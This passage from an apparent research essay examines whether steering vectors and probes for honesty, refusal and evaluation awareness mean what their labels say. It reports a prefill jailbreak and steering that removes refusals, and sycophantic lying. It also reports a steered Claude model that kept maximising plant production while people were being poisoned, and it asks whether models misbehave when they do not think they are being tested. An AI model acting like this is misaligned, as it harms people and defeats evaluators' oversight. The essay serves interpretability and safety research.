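The first experiment added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network. If the layers in between had used the vector to form a separate representation of the task, subtracting it early would have done little harm. So the effect seems to depend on the vector staying in the activations through much of the model.

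The second used the model trained to write down a state after each move. A steering vector produced the intended next state 64 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for editing the state directly. Yet only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace that the direct edit used. Shih and colleagues couldn't rule out that later layers convert the rest into the same state.

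The direct edit also produced altered activations, but the model mostly used them as real states. An altered activation can therefore keep its meaning, and we can test whether it has if we know what later layers should do with it. Researchers can also design interventions to produce activations close to natural ones. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as steering that varies by token, and trains its interventions to reproduce the activations that a prompt produces.

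### What steering is evidence of

A behaviour produced by steering shows what the network can be made to do, which need not be what any text would make it do. Mishra and colleagues compared steering against refusal with a simple attack through text, which starts the model's answer for it with a compliant word. On 572 harmful requests, the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model stopped refusing 93 per cent of the time under the text attack and 99 per cent under steering. For a version trained to resist harmful changes to its activations, the figures were 0 and 91 per cent. Someone who tested that version only by steering would have badly overestimated the risk from this text attack. (The scoring looked only for stock phrases of refusal, and other text attacks might have worked.)

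Text can sometimes produce the same behaviour as a steering vector, even if it can't produce the same activation. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, optimised text reproduced the effect of an "answer in German" vector almost perfectly. Whether text can do this for other behaviours has to be tested case by case.

This matters most when researchers use steering to simulate a situation they can't easily stage. Mishra and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic suppressed a Claude model's awareness of being evaluated. The model had given almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but with one steering vector the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8 per cent. The model may behave worse when it isn't aware of being tested, which is what the researchers wanted to know. Or the vector may have caused the misbehaviour by pushing the model into a state that no conversation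 would produce. Testing random vectors that disturb the model equally would help to separate these explanations. A stronger check would be to make the tests more realistic until the model's awareness falls without steering, and see whether the same misbehaviour appears.

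## Whether the meaning is the intended one and holds in new contexts

Even if a steered activation behaves just like a natural one, the direction may have the wrong name. In the invented bank example, the "candour" vector also carried a tendency to mention charges. Researchers have found the same fault in real directions by testing them in new settings.

### Honesty and obedience

To find a direction for honesty, a researcher might tell a model to answer honestly in half of the prompts and dishonestly in the other half. The instruction may put the model in a state that means "I will answer honestly". It also informs the model that the human wants an honest answer. Let a be the change in the activation that comes with the intention, and b the change that comes with knowing what the human wants. Every contrast pair then differs by

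a + b

To separate the truth of an answer from the instruction that preceded it, researchers need texts in which the two don't match, such as a true answer that follows an instruction to lie.

Zou and colleagues built their honesty direction from instructions of this kind. They put the same true scientific statements after both instructions, so the "dishonest" half contains no false statements. The halves differ in the instruction and in whether the statement obeys it.

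In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) checked what such probes detect. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions where the assistant was right and the character was wrong, which left 8,916 answers. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's default answer. A probe could do well just by recognising the character's prompt, so they also tested each probe with the assistant's and the character's answers both placed after that prompt.

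Another test checks whether a detector responds to truth or to obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers are "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. A perfect truth detector would have an AUROC of 1, and a perfect obedience detector would have 0. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Character's prompt before false answers only | Character's prompt before both | Truth against obedience |
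|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, with a fitted classifier | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Similar statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

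All the earlier probes in the table score reasonably well in the first column, but they give a higher honesty score to a false answer that follows instructions than to a true answer that violates them. Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row. Its training data included questions with system prompts that called for the wrong answer, so following instructions meant answering falsely. This change to the data fixed most of the problem with the earlier probes.

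The improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence than the perfect score on obedience, because the probe was not trained on those answers, while the training data was designed to remove the confusion with obedience. Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The researchers also discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. In the remaining data, the model's beliefs are always true and usually match what most people say, so a probe for widely accepted claims would pass as well as a probe for the model's beliefs.

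### Truth from one domain to another

Transfer to a new topic is weak evidence if the texts share a format. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one kind of fact detected lies about other kinds perfectly. But every lie followed the same role-play template, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

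In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical conduct. Probes trained on each type worked well on the others and on some existing tests of strategic deception.

They failed on two new kinds of lie, with an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both. In the *sycophantic* kind, the model answers a science question, then switches its answer to the one preferred by a user who claims a doctorate. In the *expectation-inverted* kind, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count a true statement here as a lie because it goes against what the user expects.

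Von Klinski and colleagues would have given the second kind the opposite label, because a true statement agrees with the assistant's default belief whatever the prompt asks for. Neither labelling is a mistake, because "honest" can mean saying what is true, saying what one believes, or not misleading the listener. In role-play, a statement can be honest in one of these senses but not in another. Researchers have to specify which sense an honesty probe is supposed to detect before they ask whether it transfers.

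When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each as a probe trained on that domain alone. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. But a direction can separate the examples in every domain without representing anything general. Suppose true and false factual statements have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained only on the factual statements has direction (1, 0) and scores both answers zero. A probe with direction (1, 1) classifies all four examples correctly, although the two domains' directions are orthogonal.

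Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain their steering results in Llama 3.1 8B. Domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of a right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are tiny (multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93), and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts. Ying and colleagues also found several mutually perpendicular directions that each detected truth in all domains, so the general direction isn't unique.

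One measure predicted almost exactly which probes would transfer. For probes w_A and w_B and test data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

which accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. It is also simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. If w_B already detects lies well in the new domain, a probe whose scores correlate with those of w_B must do so too. Computing it takes a probe for the new domain, so it can explain a failure but can't warn of one in a domain where nobody has labelled data.

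The meaning of a direction can also change when developers train the model further. Probes trained on four of the five types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained only to predict text, and 0.62 in the chat version.

A probe can fail to transfer to a new task even when the model has the relevant information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe scored 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 on three new tasks, while probes trained on those tasks scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. A company that monitors for deception has to rely on transfer for the kinds it hasn't thought of, because it has no labelled examples of them to train on.

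### Several concepts in one vector

When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as *superposition*, some of their directions must overlap, and better contrast pairs would not help. For example, if 10,000 concepts have random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/64. Adding a vector of length 10 along one concept's direction raises that concept's reading by 10 and changes each of the others by about 0.16, which is negligible for any single concept. But the combined size of the other changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 16, which is more than the intended change.

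A model can tolerate such overlap as long as few concepts are active at once and very small readings have little effect on its later layers. But steering at ten times the strength raises the typical unwanted change to 1.6, which may make many of the other readings large enough to affect those layers. A vector's label could therefore be accurate at low strength but not at high strength. Related concepts would be affected at lower strengths, because their directions probably overlap more than random ones do.

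### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that means the same thing in every context should at least shift the model's output in the same direction on every input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and attitudes, on a Llama and a Qwen chat model. They added each difference-in-means vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the model's output score for the wanted answer minus its score for the unwanted one. The slope of this difference against strength is the vector's *steerability*.

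The slope varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. For many behaviours it was negative on almost half of the questions, meaning that adding the vector made the wanted answer less likely on those questions. Part of the variation came from whether the wanted answer was labelled "A" or "B". One vector for accepting correction worked better when the wanted answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Tan and colleagues had randomised the letter of the wanted answer to prevent the vector from simply standing for a letter, but this balancing did not remove the bias.

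They also changed the prompts, for example by adding an instruction to show less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, where steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

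*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used 36 of these behaviours and Llama 2 7B to look for signs in the activations that steering would be unreliable. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours could be steered well.

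*Directional agreement* is the average cosine between the steering vector and each contrast pair's activation difference. The steering vector is the mean of these differences, so it is shorter when they point in different directions. A single pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, the average cosine is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and under 0.25 for the least steerable. Even for the most steerable behaviours, the steering vector is then about 60 degrees from a typical pair's difference.

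*Separation* is how far apart the two groups lie along the steering vector, compared with their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances are those of the positions along the vector. For the four toy activations, the positions are 3 and 2 in one group and 1 and 0 in the other, so d′ is 2/0.5 = 4. Both measures had significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. For the six most steerable behaviours, steering raised the score difference by 2.1 to 3.2, depending on how the training prompts were written, but 10 to 23 per cent of questions moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half of the questions moved the wrong way.

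These checks are quick and worth running, but agreement between the differences doesn't show that a vector has the intended meaning. When the training prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, the differences agreed much more closely and ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This is probably because all the pairs then shared the difference between the two instructions, which is consistent whether or not it has much to do with the behaviour. Vectors made for the same behaviour from different styles of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. They tended to succeed on the same behaviours, but often on different questions.

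### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured off-target effects on a larger scale. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five methods, and then tested everything else on 18 data sets. For the n data sets outside the target, they define *entanglement* as

√( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

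Squares can't cancel, so rises and falls both count. (Chance alone also makes the result positive.)

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, changed most, deteriorating by 76 per cent in the worst case. Removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Testing only the steered model's reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes.

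The side effects also differed between methods, even when their vectors had the same target and would have had the same label. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to invent fewer facts, a principal-component vector also made the model contradict its source texts less, while a difference-in-means vector made it contradict them more.

These were the worst of many combinations, and most results were much smaller. Siu and colleagues had discarded settings that disturbed the model too much on ordinary prompts. Without that filter, the target effects on refusal and hallucination grew, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases gave a better trade-off for those two targets, though not for bias. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause but say their data can't establish it.

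A side effect also doesn't prove that a vector mixes concepts. The steered model was compared with the unsteered model, but it should be compared with how the model would behave after reading a text that changed only the target concept. A prompt that makes a model more careful about facts, for example, might also shift its political answers.

### A direction for being tested

In its safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic tried to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated. It used sparse autoencoder features that had become more active during training on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* lists labels for these features including "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety", none of which is "I am being tested". According to *Tim Hua's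 Shortform*, Anthropic also used contrast pairs that introduced a scenario as either fictional or real.

In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model was supposed to run an industrial plant without supervision. The unsteered model declined, responding that this looked like a test. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it ran the plant and kept maximising production while reports came in of 47 people poisoned by the river water. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing such features made the model mention testing much less often and in some cases raised the rate of misaligned behaviour.

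Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. It had an earlier version of the model respond ten times to each of 100 tempting scenarios, and compared the activity of four features with the model's behaviour. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misbehaviour weakly, though better than chance, and Anthropic concludes that they explain a small part of the variation. It adds that this need not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It also notes that even the steered model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models.

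So the features affect behaviour, probably in ordinary use as well, but their meaning is less clear. They could encode a belief about being tested, the artificial look of a prompt, the format of a benchmark, or plain wariness. A model that is less suspicious of its instructions might obey a reckless plant manager more readily, whatever it believes about tests. Šekrst and Geld raise the same doubt about Anthropic's later measurements with natural language autoencoders. Hua reports that steering Claude Opus 4.5 made it mention tests less often but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. He guesses that changes in training had made the model rely less on the thought of being tested. The vectors may also have represented something different in that model.

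Benchmark formatting is the easiest of these to test for. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) collected benchmark questions and real user requests. She then added user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and casual text from a dialogue test, so that both formats appeared in both evaluations and real use. For Llama 3.1 8B, she trained a standard probe on the first two groups and a paired probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

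| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual text from a dialogue test | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detected prompt format. It seems premature to take the paired probe's success as a sign that the model also represents the evaluation context, as Devbunova does, because the paired probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sources, and it may have learned to recognise those sources. The casual "evaluation" prompts were opening lines of dialogue that gave no indication of a test. A useful control would be to regroup the four sources arbitrarily and test whether a probe learns that grouping equally well.

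The wording of prompts affects a direction as much as their format does. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then used all 36 pairings with the same tasks. Directions from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairings averaged 0.37. In four Qwen models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variation in how well the directions separated tests from real use. Depending on the wording, larger models appeared either more aware of evaluation (a correlation of 0.94 with size) or less aware (−0.82). Noël notes that these results concern the measurement, not whether models represent being tested.

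To separate the readings, researchers could use prompts that fit only one of them:

- A student pastes in a multiple-choice question from a worksheet. Only a direction for benchmark formatting should respond.
- A novelist asks for edits to a clumsy, invented email thread, which looks artificial but isn't a test.
- A customer forwards a suspected scam and asks what to do, which calls for wariness.
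- A real user's request arrives unchanged, except for a credible notice that the developer will grade the reply. Only a direction for being tested should respond.

Researchers would write many versions of each kind, build a direction from each kind, and suppress the directions one at a time in the tempting scenarios, at strengths that disturb the model equally. If only suppressing the grading-notice direction led to misbehaviour, that would be good evidence for a belief about being tested. If suppressing the scam-email direction also led to misbehaviour, wariness would be the simpler explanation.

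A commenter replying to Hua proposed an even closer comparison, between real user requests and tests made from them to imitate them as exactly as possible. Hua thought the open models of the time couldn't tell such pairs apart, but newer models may be able to. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. But unless the evaluations looked just like real use, that result is open to the same rival interpretations.
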